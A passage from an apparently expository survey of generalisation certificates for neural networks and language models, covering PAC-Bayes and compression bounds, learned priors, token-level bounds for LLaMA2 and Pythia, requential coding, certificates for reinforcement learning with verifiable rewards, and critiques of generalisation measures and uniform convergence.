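In *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (2020), Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues used the bound as the training objective from the start. With a prior centred on random weights, a small convolutional network (a type suited to images) had a certified error of 21.7% on ten-class MNIST and a test error of 5.1%. The same architecture trained normally had a test error of 0.9%. The divergence term kept the weights close to their random starting point, which improved the certificate but raised the test error.

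Lotfi and colleagues returned to fixed networks with short codes. Instead of training a large network and compressing it afterwards, they restricted training to networks that were already easy to describe. The weights are

θ = θ₀ + Mw,

where θ₀ is a random starting point, M is a fixed random matrix and w is a short list of numbers. Training changes only w. Since θ₀ and M come from a random seed, they belong to the decoder, and the code needs to describe only w. For MNIST, w had 1,000 entries, each rounded to one of seven values, and the whole code took 0.38 KB, or about 3,100 bits. That figure includes the few bits that state which length and rounding scheme they chose.

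The certified error was 11.6% on MNIST, 58.2% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten categories) and 93.5% on ImageNet. The tables of certificates list no test errors, but the code lengths imply that the compressed networks misclassified about 4% of the training images on MNIST and roughly a third on CIFAR-10. So more than half of the 58.2% comes from a poor fit to the training data. A longer code would improve the fit but also raise the penalty.

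Replacing the random θ₀ with a network already trained on ImageNet lowered the certificate for CIFAR-10 to 35.1%. The code then describes only the changes needed for the new task, as in Lamb and colleagues' later work on guardrail models.

### Priors learned from part of the data

The largest improvements came from a better prior. *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020) explains that the divergence often dominates the bound, and that keeping it small requires a prior that essentially predicts the posterior. A prior centred on random weights cannot do this. The paper also proves that for some learning problems a tight bound is possible only with a data-dependent prior.

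However, the original theorems rule out such priors, as *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) notes. The usual remedy is to split the sample, train the prior on one part, and evaluate the bound on the other. *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) states that if the second part has m examples, the Langford–Seeger bound holds with m in place of n and the average training error measured only on that part. The proof still works because the prior is independent of the examples used to evaluate the bound. The posterior may use both parts.

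*Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018) gives a way to avoid splitting the sample. The prior can depend on the whole sample if the training method is differentially private, which means that changing any one example barely alters the probabilities of the method's outputs. The resulting bound is looser. In a comparison by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues on MNIST, the best certificate from this approach was 21%, for a network with a 12% test error. For the same architecture, splitting the sample gave a certificate of 2.8% and a test error of 2.0%.

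Their convolutional network did better, with a certified error on MNIST that fell from 21.7% to 1.55% when the prior was trained on half of the data. Its test error was 1.04%. On CIFAR-10, a 15-layer network with about 13 million weights and a prior trained on 70% of the data had a certified error of 16.7% and a test error of 14.75%. Ordinary training gave a test error of 14.1%, so a certified network no longer had to be much less accurate.

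Lotfi and colleagues obtained similar improvements on every dataset they tried:

| Dataset | Certified error, prior independent of the data | Certified error, prior learned from part of the data |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 32.8% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 93.5% | 40.9% |

They then showed that the right-hand column has little to do with description length. All five certificates came from setting the length of w to zero, so the final network was the one at the centre of the prior. With no further training to describe, the divergence shrinks to the few bits needed to specify this choice. The bound becomes Hoeffding's inequality for a finished network tested on data not used to train it, which is a held-out test.

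The CIFAR-10 results of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues fit this account. The network at the centre of their learned prior already had a test error of 14.9%, and training the posterior reduced it only to 14.75%. Almost all the learning happened in the prior, and the bound does not count that learning. The certificates are valid, and useful to someone who wants to know the error rate. But they would be just as good if the prior's 13 million weights had no short description, so they are not evidence that short descriptions make networks reliable.

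García-Pérez and colleagues leave learned priors out of their 2025 paper for this reason. They write that on tasks such as CIFAR-10, the method becomes equivalent to a train-test split "with the added complexity of the PAC-Bayes framework". They also judge the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks to be "significantly weaker" than estimates from a train-test split. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* repeated that judgment in November 2026.

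Their own contribution is a set of tighter formulas and better ways to train on the bound. One of the formulas, with R for the right-hand side of the Langford–Seeger bound, is

b ≤ a + R + √(2aR),

which is simple enough to use as a training objective and accurate when a and R are small. With priors centred on random weights, their best certificates were 31.5% on MNIST, for a fully connected network, and about 74% on CIFAR-10, for a network with only 10,000 weights. For larger networks on CIFAR-10 the divergence fell to zero, which means that training left the posterior at the random prior and the network learned nothing. They present the CIFAR-10 results as the first non-vacuous ones for neural networks, but Lotfi and colleagues had already reached 58.2% in 2022 without a learned prior.

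García-Pérez and colleagues blame the divergence term, which grows with the total number of weights, although the task may need far fewer degrees of freedom. This seems right, and it would explain why Lotfi and colleagues did better on CIFAR-10, since their code describes the 3,500 numbers in w, however many weights the network has.

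## Certificates computed for language models

Language models are harder to certify than image classifiers because they can have billions of weights, the words they learn from depend on one another, and their usual loss has no upper limit. Since 2023, researchers have found methods for handling each of these problems, but some of the methods change what the certificate covers.

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token, measured in bits or nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, uniform guessing has a loss of 15.6 bits per token, so a bound above that is vacuous.

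### From trained weights to a bound

Lotfi and colleagues computed the first non-vacuous bounds for language models, and most later work follows the same outline. They started with the architecture of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights, and let training change only a short list of numbers w, as they had for image classifiers. The weights were

θ = θ₀ + LoRA(Pw),

where θ₀ is again the random starting point. The difference is that the fixed random matrix P expands w into the entries of some small matrices, and LoRA multiplies these in pairs to produce changes to the large weight matrices. Near the end of training they rounded the entries of w to a few levels, then compressed them with arithmetic coding, which spends fewer bits on common values. The size of the result, plus a few bits for settings such as the length of w, is the L in the Occam bound.

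That bound needs a loss with a limited range, so they smoothed the model's predictions by mixing in a little uniform guessing:

smoothed probability = (1 − α) × model's probability + α/V,

where V is the vocabulary size. If α is 0.01, no token gets a probability below about 1 in 5 million, so the loss never exceeds 22.3 bits. The mixing raises the loss on any token by at most 0.0145 bits. A larger α narrows the range, which reduces the penalty, but it also makes the predictions worse. The developers can choose α after training if they count it as part of the description.

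Computing the training loss on all nine billion tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, would have taken three days on eight GPUs. Lotfi and colleagues used 10,000 randomly chosen documents instead and added a small term for the sampling error, which cut the time to 45 minutes on one GPU.

Their best certificate limited the loss to 12.12 bits per token. The limit on the error rate in guessing the next token was 96.41%, compared with 99.99% for random guessing. The certified model's loss on validation text was 10.53 bits. The same architecture trained without restrictions reached 4.35 bits, but its bound was 70.76 bits. So most of the certificate's weakness came from the restrictions that made the model compressible. The method was an advance, but the certified model often wrote ungrammatical text and was not good enough to deploy.

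### Counting tokens instead of documents

The restrictions had to be severe because each document counted as one example. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) showed how to count each token as an example instead, even though tokens are not independent.

Their proof compares the loss on each token with its expected value given the preceding text. The difference between the two averages zero, whatever came before. (Sums of such differences are called martingales.) In the proof of Hoeffding's inequality, independence turned the mean of a product into a product of means. Here one can average over the last token while holding the earlier ones fixed, then over the token before it, and so on back to the start. Each step contributes the same kind of factor as before. The result is Azuma's inequality, and combining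 it with a prefix code gives

average expected loss ≤ training loss + Δ √( (L ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / (2m) ),

where m is the number of tokens and Δ is the range of the smoothed loss.

With so many more examples, the code can be much longer, and developers no longer have to severely limit the model. Lotfi and colleagues took published LLaMA2 models whose weights others had already rounded to about two bits each. They compressed the files with gzip and used the compressed sizes in the bound. For the text, they used Amber, a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens.

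| Model | Limit on loss, bits per token | Limit on next-token error |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2, 7 billion weights | 4.28 | 47.5% |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion weights | 4.51 | 47.9% |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion weights | 6.39 | 58.3% |
| Guessing | 14.97 | 99.99% |

These models write good text, and the certificates are far from vacuous. However, the largest model has the worst certificate, because its better predictions do not make up for its longer code. At exactly two bits per weight, that code would be 140 billion bits long, which adds about 20 percentage points to the limit on its next-token error, compared with about 6 for the smallest model.

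The left-hand side of the bound is an average over the contexts in the sample, with only the next token drawn afresh. Suppose the sample contains a news article that begins "The minister resigned on". The bound covers how well the model would predict other words that could have followed this opening, but not how well it would predict articles with different openings. In the extreme case where the context fully determines the next token, drawing it afresh returns the same token. The expected loss then equals the training loss, and a model could do well by memorising the text.

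Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge the restriction but argue that the bounded quantity is still informative. Many different tokens could follow most contexts, so a model that had only memorised the actual continuations would do badly on the alternatives. They also approximated the quantity for several sizes of GPT-2, using LLaMA2 to supply the alternative tokens, and found that it had a 97.9% correlation with average accuracy on other tasks. This correlation is encouraging, but it comes from a handful of models in one family, and larger models in a family tend to do better on most measures.

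Their comparison with Markov chains, which predict the next token from counts of short sequences, seems stronger evidence that the certificates reflect more than word frequencies. The best Markov chain bound on OpenWebText was 10.5 bits per token, from a chain that used one preceding token. Chains that used more tokens had worse bounds because they had to store so many counts. The bound for a quantised GPT-2 was 9.0 bits with two preceding tokens and 7.6 with 1,024.

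### Parameters per token, loss variation and quantisation

Azuma's inequality allows for the worst case, in which losses jump between the extremes of their range. An average converges faster when the individual values vary less. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) proved an inequality that uses the variation observed in the sample.

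They applied it to compute-optimal models, which get the lowest loss for a given amount of computing. Such models train on about 20 tokens per weight. If each weight takes b bits, the code length per token, in nats, is therefore C = (b ln 2)/20 plus a negligible term, however large the model is. Their bound is

true loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantisation gap.

The number of parameters per token determines C. Σ measures how far the losses deviate from those expected under the model's own probabilities. The quantisation gap is the loss added by rounding the weights. The term √(2C) accounts for smoothing.

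For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and three bits per weight, Finzi and colleagues put the total of the added terms at about 1.8 nats. With a typical training loss of 2 nats, the limit is 3.8 nats, compared with about 11 for random guessing. A loss of 2 nats is like choosing among 7 equally likely tokens, and 3.8 nats is like choosing among 45. In the same example, the main term of the Azuma bound would be about 2.6 nats, compared with 1.2 for C ln V.

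The bound was tested on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, using the text its developers had trained it on. The weights were rounded to four bits, and the largest model was left out because it did not quantise properly. The bound fell as the models grew, because the training loss, the loss variation and the quantisation gap all fell. The two largest added terms, C ln V and √(2C), stayed the same because both depend on the code length per token, which is always 0.2 bits at four bits per weight and 20 training tokens per weight.

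Finzi and colleagues suspected that larger models contain less information per weight than this. To estimate how much, they took the prequential code length of the training text, which includes the errors made early in training, and subtracted the length of the same text coded with the final model. The result grew roughly as the square root of the number of weights, so the estimate per weight should drop below four bits at around 20 to 30 billion weights. This estimate cannot support a certificate, because the difference between two code lengths is not itself a code, and nobody can reconstruct the model from it.

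### Requential coding

Ordinary prequential coding does let a receiver reconstruct the model, but the code contains the entire training text. Much of that text is unpredictable, and the code keeps paying for the unpredictable part long after the model has stopped learning from it. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, avoid this by training the model they want to describe, the student, on text that it generates itself. A second model, the teacher, trains on real text and determines which of the student's samples to use. Each training step goes as follows:

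1. The student generates a numbered series of candidate batches of text, using a random number generator with a known seed.
2. The encoder compares the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to the candidates, and accepts one by a rule that makes it a random draw from the teacher's distribution.
3. The encoder stores the number of the accepted candidate.
4. The student trains on that batch, and the next step begins.

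The receiver has the student's starting weights, the training procedure, the seed and the list of stored numbers. From these it can regenerate every accepted batch, repeat the training and obtain the same student, without the teacher or the real text.

Suppose the text consists only of the letters A and B. The student gives each a probability of one half, and the teacher gives A three quarters. If the encoder goes through the student's letters and accepts every A but only one B in three, A makes up three quarters of the accepted letters, as it would if the teacher had produced them. Qiu and colleagues use a more efficient rule, for which the average number of bits is close to the KL divergence of the teacher's distribution from the student's. In the example, this is 0.19 bits per letter if the encoder selects many letters at once, whereas coding the letters directly with the student's probabilities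 would take one bit each. Once the student's probabilities match the teacher's, the selections take almost no bits, even if the text is still as unpredictable as coin tosses.

For models with about 100 million weights, the requential code used between a tenth and a hundredth as many bits per token as the prequential code. Its total length was below four bits per weight, while the prequential code was longer than the uncompressed 32-bit weights. For compute-optimal language models, the requential code used about one bit per weight. With GPT-2's vocabulary, reducing b, the number of bits per weight, from four to one lowers C ln V + √(2C) in the bound from about 2.0 nats to 0.6.

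Qiu and colleagues also found that larger models needed fewer bits to reach the same loss. With the smallest model's final loss as the target, the code length fell as the number of weights rose about a hundredfold. A larger model learns more from each token, so the teacher supplies less information. The code length also fell when they averaged the predictions of up to eight models trained on the same stored selections. The number of weights can therefore be a misleading measure of complexity. However, part of the saving comes from the extra computing the receiver does to retrain a larger model, and Qiu and colleagues think smaller models might also be more compressible if the receiver could use as much computing on them.

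With these code lengths, the bound of Finzi and colleagues improves with model size. On two billion tokens of OpenWebText, with each character as a token, the bound on loss fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats per character as the models grew from 1.7 million to 247 million weights. Guessing uniformly among the 96 characters would give a loss of 4.56. For compute-optimal models, the bounds were tighter than those from four-bit weights, even when Qiu and colleagues assumed that rounding to four bits did not make the models worse. The bits per weight also fell as a power law in model size. If this continued indefinitely, the gap between training loss and certified loss would vanish, but the largest model they tested had about a billion weights.

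The certificate covers the distilled student, not the teacher, which is the model trained on real text. Distilling an existing model would likewise certify only the resulting student. The student follows its teacher closely, but the two have different weights and can behave differently on particular inputs.

Producing the code is also impractical. At one bit per weight and 20 tokens per weight, the code averages 0.05 bits per token, or about 26,000 bits for a batch of half a million tokens. The encoder would need to generate on the order of 2^26,000 candidates for each batch. Smaller blocks reduce the search but lengthen the code. Qiu and colleagues instead draw the training batches directly from the teacher, which gives the student the same distribution as the full procedure, and add up the expected code lengths. For one of their runs, they estimate a 99% probability that the true length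 would be within 1% of this total. This is enough for a theorem that only requires a short code to exist, but someone checking the certificate has no file to measure and would have to repeat the training and the calculation.

### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

Predicting web text is only the first stage of training. In a later stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes answers to prompts, a program checks them, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) certifies models trained this way from Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion weights.

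They first trained a teacher with ordinary reinforcement learning, using a large adapter (a set of adjustments to the frozen base model). They then trained a student with a much smaller adapter, which had 16 adjustable numbers at each of 249 places in the network, or 3,984 in all. The student wrote its own answers and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token, which gave it far more feedback than a single reward per answer. Finally, they rounded the 3,984 numbers to five levels and compressed them. The description also includes 80 bits for the values of the levels and 4 bits for choosing the best of ten numbers of levels.

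The large adapter does not loosen the bound because, as with the Occam bound, the limit depends only on the final hypothesis and its score. Developers can therefore search with a large network and count only the small one in the bound. When Zhu and colleagues instead trained the small adapter directly by reinforcement learning, the certified accuracy was 15% lower on average. A standard adapter on the same base model gave vacuous bounds.

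A further difficulty was that a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Zhu and colleagues draw the random numbers first, independently of the adapter. At each step, the model adds a different one to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. This is equivalent to ordinary sampling if the random numbers have a suitable distribution. The answer is then a fixed function of the prompt, the random numbers and the adapter, so the usual argument applies.

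They measured accuracy on 4,096 of the training prompts in each domain, with 64 answers per prompt. With 95% probability, the true accuracy is at least the measured accuracy minus a penalty. The last column below follows from their formula.

| Domain | Training prompts | Bits in the adapter | Penalty, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
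| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

This agrees with the reported finding that certified accuracy was within 6 to 11% of measured accuracy. The students kept 84 to 97% of their teachers' accuracy and were on average 14,796 times more compressible. Every certificate also exceeded the base model's measured accuracy, by 9 to 51 percentage points, so training produced gains that should carry over to new prompts from the same source.

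The largest gain was on database queries, where the base model got only about 5% right. Some of this gain may come from learning the required answer format, since the checker rejects answers without the right tags. The number of independent examples is also debatable, because the 2.5 million questions refer to only 16,583 databases. If users brought a new database with each question, it would be safer to count databases instead of questions, which would raise the penalty to nearly 50 points.

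### What the frozen model is allowed to know

The programming adapter takes 3,426 bits, but it does nothing without the base model, whose four billion weights take 64 billion bits at 16 bits each. Zhu and colleagues treat the base model as part of the decoder and count only the adapter's bits. This is valid only if the base model is independent of the sample used for the certificate.

Suppose a base model can solve 40% of new mathematics problems, but its developers unintentionally trained it on the answers to 30% of the problems in the sample. It will get those right and 40% of the rest, for a score of 58%. After subtracting a penalty of 11 points, the certified minimum accuracy on new problems would be 47%, which is higher than the true 40%. The code length and the arithmetic would both be correct. The error is the same as with the birthday table, except that here the information about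 the sample is hidden in billions of weights.

The condition applies only to the particular sample. A base model may have learned from millions of other problems of the same kind, which is the main reason a short adapter can work so well.

Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether Qwen3.5-4B's training data included their prompts. They took the prompts from public collections, including benchmarks such as MMLU and ARC, that were available before the model's release in 2026. Some overlap therefore seems quite possible, although it might not be large enough to make a certificate false. Until someone rules it out, the certificates depend on an assumption that nobody has checked. The most convincing remedy would be to use prompts written after the base model was finished, or private ones that its developers could not have obtained.

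Another remedy is to include the base model in the description length as well. Lotfi and colleagues did this for LLaMA2, where the code contains all the weights and the decoder contains little besides the architecture and decompression software. They did not know what text Meta had used to train the models, but their bound did not require this information. However, this remedy works only with an enormous sample. Even at two bits per weight, Qwen3.5-4B would add about 17,500 bits for each of the 456,285 mathematics prompts, and a bound becomes vacuous at about 2.9 bits per prompt.

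The same condition applies if developers adapt a model by changing only its instructions. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) treats each possible prompt as a hypothesis and uses a language model's probability for the prompt as its prior weight, so natural phrasings get short codes. Akinwande and colleagues introduced this idea in 2023 for tasks with more data. Madras and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to label online comments as hate speech or not. Their best result came from the prompt "Is this hate speech?", which takes about 25 bits when the prior already mentions hate speech detection. The certified error was 46.8% at 90% confidence, and the error on test data was 11.2%.

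Such a bound is valid if the comments are an i.i.d. sample and neither Gemini nor the text that sets the prior depends on them. For the best result, the prior text was a general sentence about the task, which seems to meet this condition. In another experiment, the researchers derived the prior text from prompts that had scored well in an earlier run, so a valid bound would need comments not used in that run. Their search also tested the more promising prompts on more comments, while the standard theorem assumes a sample size fixed in advance. Because there were only a few hundred comments and the bound is close to one half, the result is best read as a demonstration that prompts can have very short codes.

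### Charging for features or behaviour

Two proposals from 2026 measure something other than the length of a file. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The paper's penalty depends on how many features the model uses across the data. The paper reports non-vacuous bounds for GPT-2 small and Gemma-2B with about 50,000 samples.

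Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal freeze both the model and the autoencoder before drawing the sample, and they assume that the sequences are i.i.d. and that a fixed pool of features covers nearly all inputs. Hoeffding's inequality for a single fixed hypothesis already applies to a frozen model, with no penalty for complexity. They concede that it would give a tighter bound and say that theirs is meant to link generalisation to the model's internal structure. But since Hoeffding's inequality gives a better guarantee without using features, the certificate is weak evidence that sparse features make the model reliable.

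Different sets of weights can behave identically, especially after rounding. *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (Eamaz and Soltanalian, 2026) therefore adds up the prior probabilities of all sets of weights that have the same loss on every input. If three sets are equally probable and two of them behave alike, naming their shared behaviour takes one bit less than naming either set. A PAC-Bayes bound gives a similar saving when many adjustments work equally well.

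Establishing that two implementations behave alike is difficult. Eamaz and Soltanalian could check every input for tiny networks with nine weights and 125 possible inputs, but not for a language model. When they find a group of implementations that agree on the sample, they need fresh, independent inputs to bound how often its members disagree elsewhere, and this adds a term to the overall bound. Some of their audits vary only selected layers and hold the rest of the model fixed, so those guarantees are conditional on the fixed part, just as an adapter's certificate is conditional on its base model. The prior must also be independent of the sample.

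### What the certified number measures

Most of these certificates bound next-token loss, which measures how well a model predicts text like the sample, not whether its statements are true. If a misconception is common on the web, a good predictor of web text must give it a high probability. A low loss also does not imply that a model will refuse a dangerous request. The chat versions of LLaMA2 had worse bounds than the original models, because tuning a model for dialogue makes it worse at predicting ordinary text. Choosing between them by their certificates would therefore favour the version less suited to conversation. Finzi and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest that bounding the gap in quality between generated and natural text may be more relevant.

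Task rewards are closer to what users want, but they measure only what the checker can detect. In mathematics, the checker looks only at the final answer, so a correct answer reached by a faulty argument gets the full reward. A program can pass its unit tests and still have a security flaw. A wrong database query can return the right result by coincidence. The certificates of Zhu and colleagues are about how often answers pass these checks.

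The theorems would apply to any loss with a limited range, including the rate of false or harmful answers, and the certificates for guardrail models bound an error rate of this kind. The theorems require a scoring rule that detects the failure and a sample from the distribution of inputs the model will receive. Zhu and colleagues state that their bounds fail when the prompts in use come from a different distribution, unless labelled data from that distribution are also available.

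## Whether description length predicts which networks generalise

A certificate limits how high a network's error rate can be, but it may not show which of several networks will do best on new data. Suppose three networks have true error rates of 5%, 10% and 20%, and certified limits of 90%, 80% and 70%. All three limits are correct, but the network with the lowest limit has the highest error rate. Similarly, the largest LLaMA2 model predicts text best but has the weakest certificate.

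Conversely, a score with no theorem behind it might rank the three networks correctly without bounding any of their error rates. Such scores are called generalisation measures, and many come from bounds whose constants have been dropped. Researchers usually use them to predict the generalisation gap, which is the true error minus the training error.

### Networks that fit random labels

Much of the interest in these measures goes back to *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues. They replaced the labels of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 with random ones and trained ordinary image classifiers on them. The networks learned the random labels, but they could only guess on new images and got about 90% wrong. When trained on the true labels, one of these networks also reached zero training error, but it got only about 14% of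 new images wrong.

Neither the number of parameters nor the VC dimension can explain this difference, because both are the same in the two cases. Nor can anything else that depends only on the architecture, sample size and training error. A valid bound that uses only these quantities has to allow for an error of 90%, and it gives the same limit for the network that learned the true labels.

Description length is a property of the trained network, so it can differ between a network trained on true labels and one trained on random labels. Random labels hardly compress, so a network that reproduces them for the 60,000 training images of MNIST, with ten possible labels each, needs about 199,000 bits. The compressed MNIST network of Lotfi and colleagues took 3,100 bits and got about 4% of the training images wrong. Listing those mistakes with their correct labels takes roughly another 22,000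 bits, so the true labels compress to about 25,000 bits, about an eighth of their uncompressed length.

These are extreme cases, however. In practice people compare networks that have all learned the true labels.

### Thousands of networks compared

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) varied batch size, learning rate, depth, width, optimiser, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and dropout (switching off random units during training). They used three settings for each and trained a network on CIFAR-10 for every combination, which made 2,187 networks. Repeats and a second dataset, of house numbers, brought the total above 10,000. They stopped training at the same low loss each time, so that a measure could not predict generalisation merely by detecting which networks fitted the training data better.

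They tested more than 40 measures by checking, for pairs of networks, whether the one with the higher score also had the larger generalisation gap. The table shows some of their correlations, converted into the share of pairs that the measure put in the right order, with ties counted as half.

| Measure | What it depends on | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, scaled to the weights | Worst-case change in the weights that the network tolerates | 74% |
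| Path norm | Sizes of the weights along paths through the network | 69% |
| PAC-Bayes | Random noise in the weights that the network tolerates | 65% |
| Number of parameters | Architecture | 41% |
| Spectral bound | Product of the layers' largest stretching factors | 23% |

Guessing would order 50% of pairs correctly, and the true generalisation gaps with a little noise added ordered 86% correctly. The sharpness and PAC-Bayes measures are the closest to description length, since a weight that tolerates more noise takes fewer bits to describe. They were the most successful group, but the PAC-Bayes measure in the table did well only for some changes. It ordered about 85% of pairs correctly when only the learning rate differed, but about 46% when only the width or only the dropout differed.

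An overall score can also be misleading. Jiang and colleagues point out that a measure that detected only depth, and guessed when depth was the same, would order 68% of all pairs of networks correctly. They therefore also averaged over comparisons between networks that differed in a single training choice. On this test, the depth-only measure scores about 56% and the scaled sharpness measure scores 76%.

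*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) reports that even this average hides failures. The paper examines the worst case for 24 measures, using 1.6 million comparisons. For every measure, at least one change of training settings made it predict the wrong direction of change in the generalisation gap every time. Most measures worked when the amount of training data changed. None was reliable when depth changed, although some PAC-Bayes measures worked in some cases. Width was hard to test because only 328 of 4,000 comparisons showed a change in the gap larger than the noise.

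This standard is severe, since one bad setting is enough to fail it. It seems right for a theory meant to explain generalisation, but too strict for a rule of thumb. However, someone who only wants a ranking can test the networks on held-out data. Dziugaite and colleagues note that such a test estimates the error precisely but gives almost no insight into why a network does well.

Zhang and Louis report a related problem in *Position* (2025). They trained ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on pictures of clothing. Switching the optimiser moved the path norm from a starting value of about 100,000 to about 0.1 but barely changed the test error. Even a stable measure can predict generalisation poorly. The number of parameters was among the most stable measures in their tests, yet it ranks networks by how well they generalise worse than guessing does.

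Zhang and Louis also examined the compression bounds of Lotfi and colleagues. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the complexity term barely changed as the training set grew. Much of the bound came from the compressed network's training errors, although modern networks often make almost none. Zhang and Louis conclude that the bound arguably reflects the quality of the compression scheme rather than the reason the original network generalises.

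The length is constant partly because the method fixes in advance how many numbers the code contains. A harder dataset then raises the training error instead, and the full limit does separate the two datasets. But the criticism of the explanation seems fair, because a compressed network that makes many training errors does not reveal much about an original that makes almost none.

### Where uniform convergence fails

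Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, gave a reason to doubt that better proofs would produce better measures. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST and evaluated two published bounds that depend on the size of the weights. At the rates they measured, using 16 times as much data cuts the test error to less than a third but makes the bounds more than six times as large.

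They traced the problem to uniform convergence, the technique behind these bounds. A uniform convergence bound limits the difference between training error and true error, in both directions, for every hypothesis in a class at once. It may fail on a small fraction of samples, but these must be the same samples for all the hypotheses.

Their main counterexample is a linear classifier. Each input has a few informative coordinates and very many that contain only noise. Training puts weight on the informative coordinates but also adds up the noise in the training examples. The accumulated noise has almost no effect on new inputs, so the true error is at most a tiny ε.

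Reversing the sign of all the noise in the training sample produces a sample that the classifier gets entirely wrong. This altered sample was exactly as probable as the original, so a bound that holds with high probability must hold for at least some of these altered samples. On those, the classifier has a true error of at most ε and a sample error of 1, so the bound on the difference must be at least 1 − ε. This remains true even if the class contains only classifiers that the training method actually produces, all with a true error of at most ε.

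Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a neural network trained to distinguish two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. When they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network got all the new points wrong.

The theorem rules out two-sided bounds as an explanation in these examples. It does not show that they fail for every network, or settle what happens with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. It would not apply to a purely one-sided bound, but it does apply to the standard ways of using PAC-Bayes bounds on a single unmodified network. The theorem is also consistent with the result that a class is learnable only if uniform convergence holds for it. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that one algorithm can still do well on one distribution when uniform convergence cannot explain why.

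The theorem applies to the Occam bound on the original classifier. The bound's proof can limit the gap between training and test error in both directions with one extra bit, so in the linear example every code must give most of the trained classifiers codewords so long that the bound is nearly vacuous. Setting the noise weights to zero gives a simplified classifier that takes only a few numbers to describe, and Nagarajan and Kolter agree that it has a non-vacuous bound. The theorem therefore does not affect certificates for compressed networks, but in this example it rules out using uniform convergence to extend such a certificate to the original classifier.

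*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) replied that one can apply uniform convergence to a stand-in for the learned classifier and then compare the two. One of its examples is a classifier that reads, say, 100 yes-or-no features and errs only on inputs that match a training example with every feature flipped. After 1,000 training examples, its true error is practically zero, but it misclassifies almost all of the flipped training examples, so uniform convergence fails as before.

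The stand-in averages over the classifiers that would result from redrawing the first 20 features of each training example at random. On average it has the same true error as the original classifier, but it retains too little information about the sample to fail on the flipped version. The formula of Negrea and colleagues then limits the original's expected error to about 1.4%.

This makes uniform convergence usable again, but it also requires a bound on the difference between the network and its stand-in. That bound is manageable in their examples but much harder to obtain for a large trained network. Most certificates for neural networks cover only the compressed or noisy stand-in, so they don't need this bound.

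### Bounds that cannot be tight everywhere

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true error for all training methods and all data distributions. Suppose a class of networks can label some set of d inputs in every possible way, and the sample has at most d/2 examples. They proved that no bound that depends only on the sample, the trained network and the class can then be uniformly tight, however the bound is derived.

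For example, suppose there are 60,000 images and the network correctly labels all 30,000 in the sample. It might also be right about the other 30,000, perhaps because its developers happened to guess the true rule. Or the remaining labels might be unrelated to its answers, in which case it gets about half of them wrong and its true error across all 60,000 images is about 1/4. The bound has the same inputs in both cases, so it must give the same number, which will differ from the true error by at least about 1/8 in one of them.

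Information about the training method helps, but if a method learns some targets well, then under fairly general conditions no bound for it can be tight across all targets. In one artificial problem with 11 possible labels, any estimate of the true error is off by about 0.45 or more at least 40% of the time.

Neither theorem implies that a bound is false or that it is loose in a particular case. Gastpar and colleagues think that some compression bounds fall under the first theorem, but acknowledge that this is debatable. The Occam bound does seem to, since it uses only the training error, the sample size and a code fixed in advance. Any such code gives most labellings long codewords. If the true labelling is one of these, the bound will be far too high even for a network that has learned it, though for a certificate, overstating the error is safer than understating it.

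Gastpar and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a bound state either the distributions for which it is tight or its assumptions about the training method. The Occam bound suits distributions that some short hypothesis fits well. Whether training tends to find such hypotheses is an empirical question.

### A built-in preference for simple functions

Some evidence comes from untrained networks. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2019), Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis repeatedly set the weights of a small network at random. The network had seven yes-or-no inputs, so a list of 128 answers, one for each possible input, describes its behaviour. They measured the complexity of each list with a Lempel–Ziv method, which is similar to zip compression and counts the new patterns needed to build up the list.

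Simple lists turned up repeatedly, and the probability of a list fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose. If all of the about 3 × 10^38 possible lists were equally likely, the same one would almost never turn up twice.

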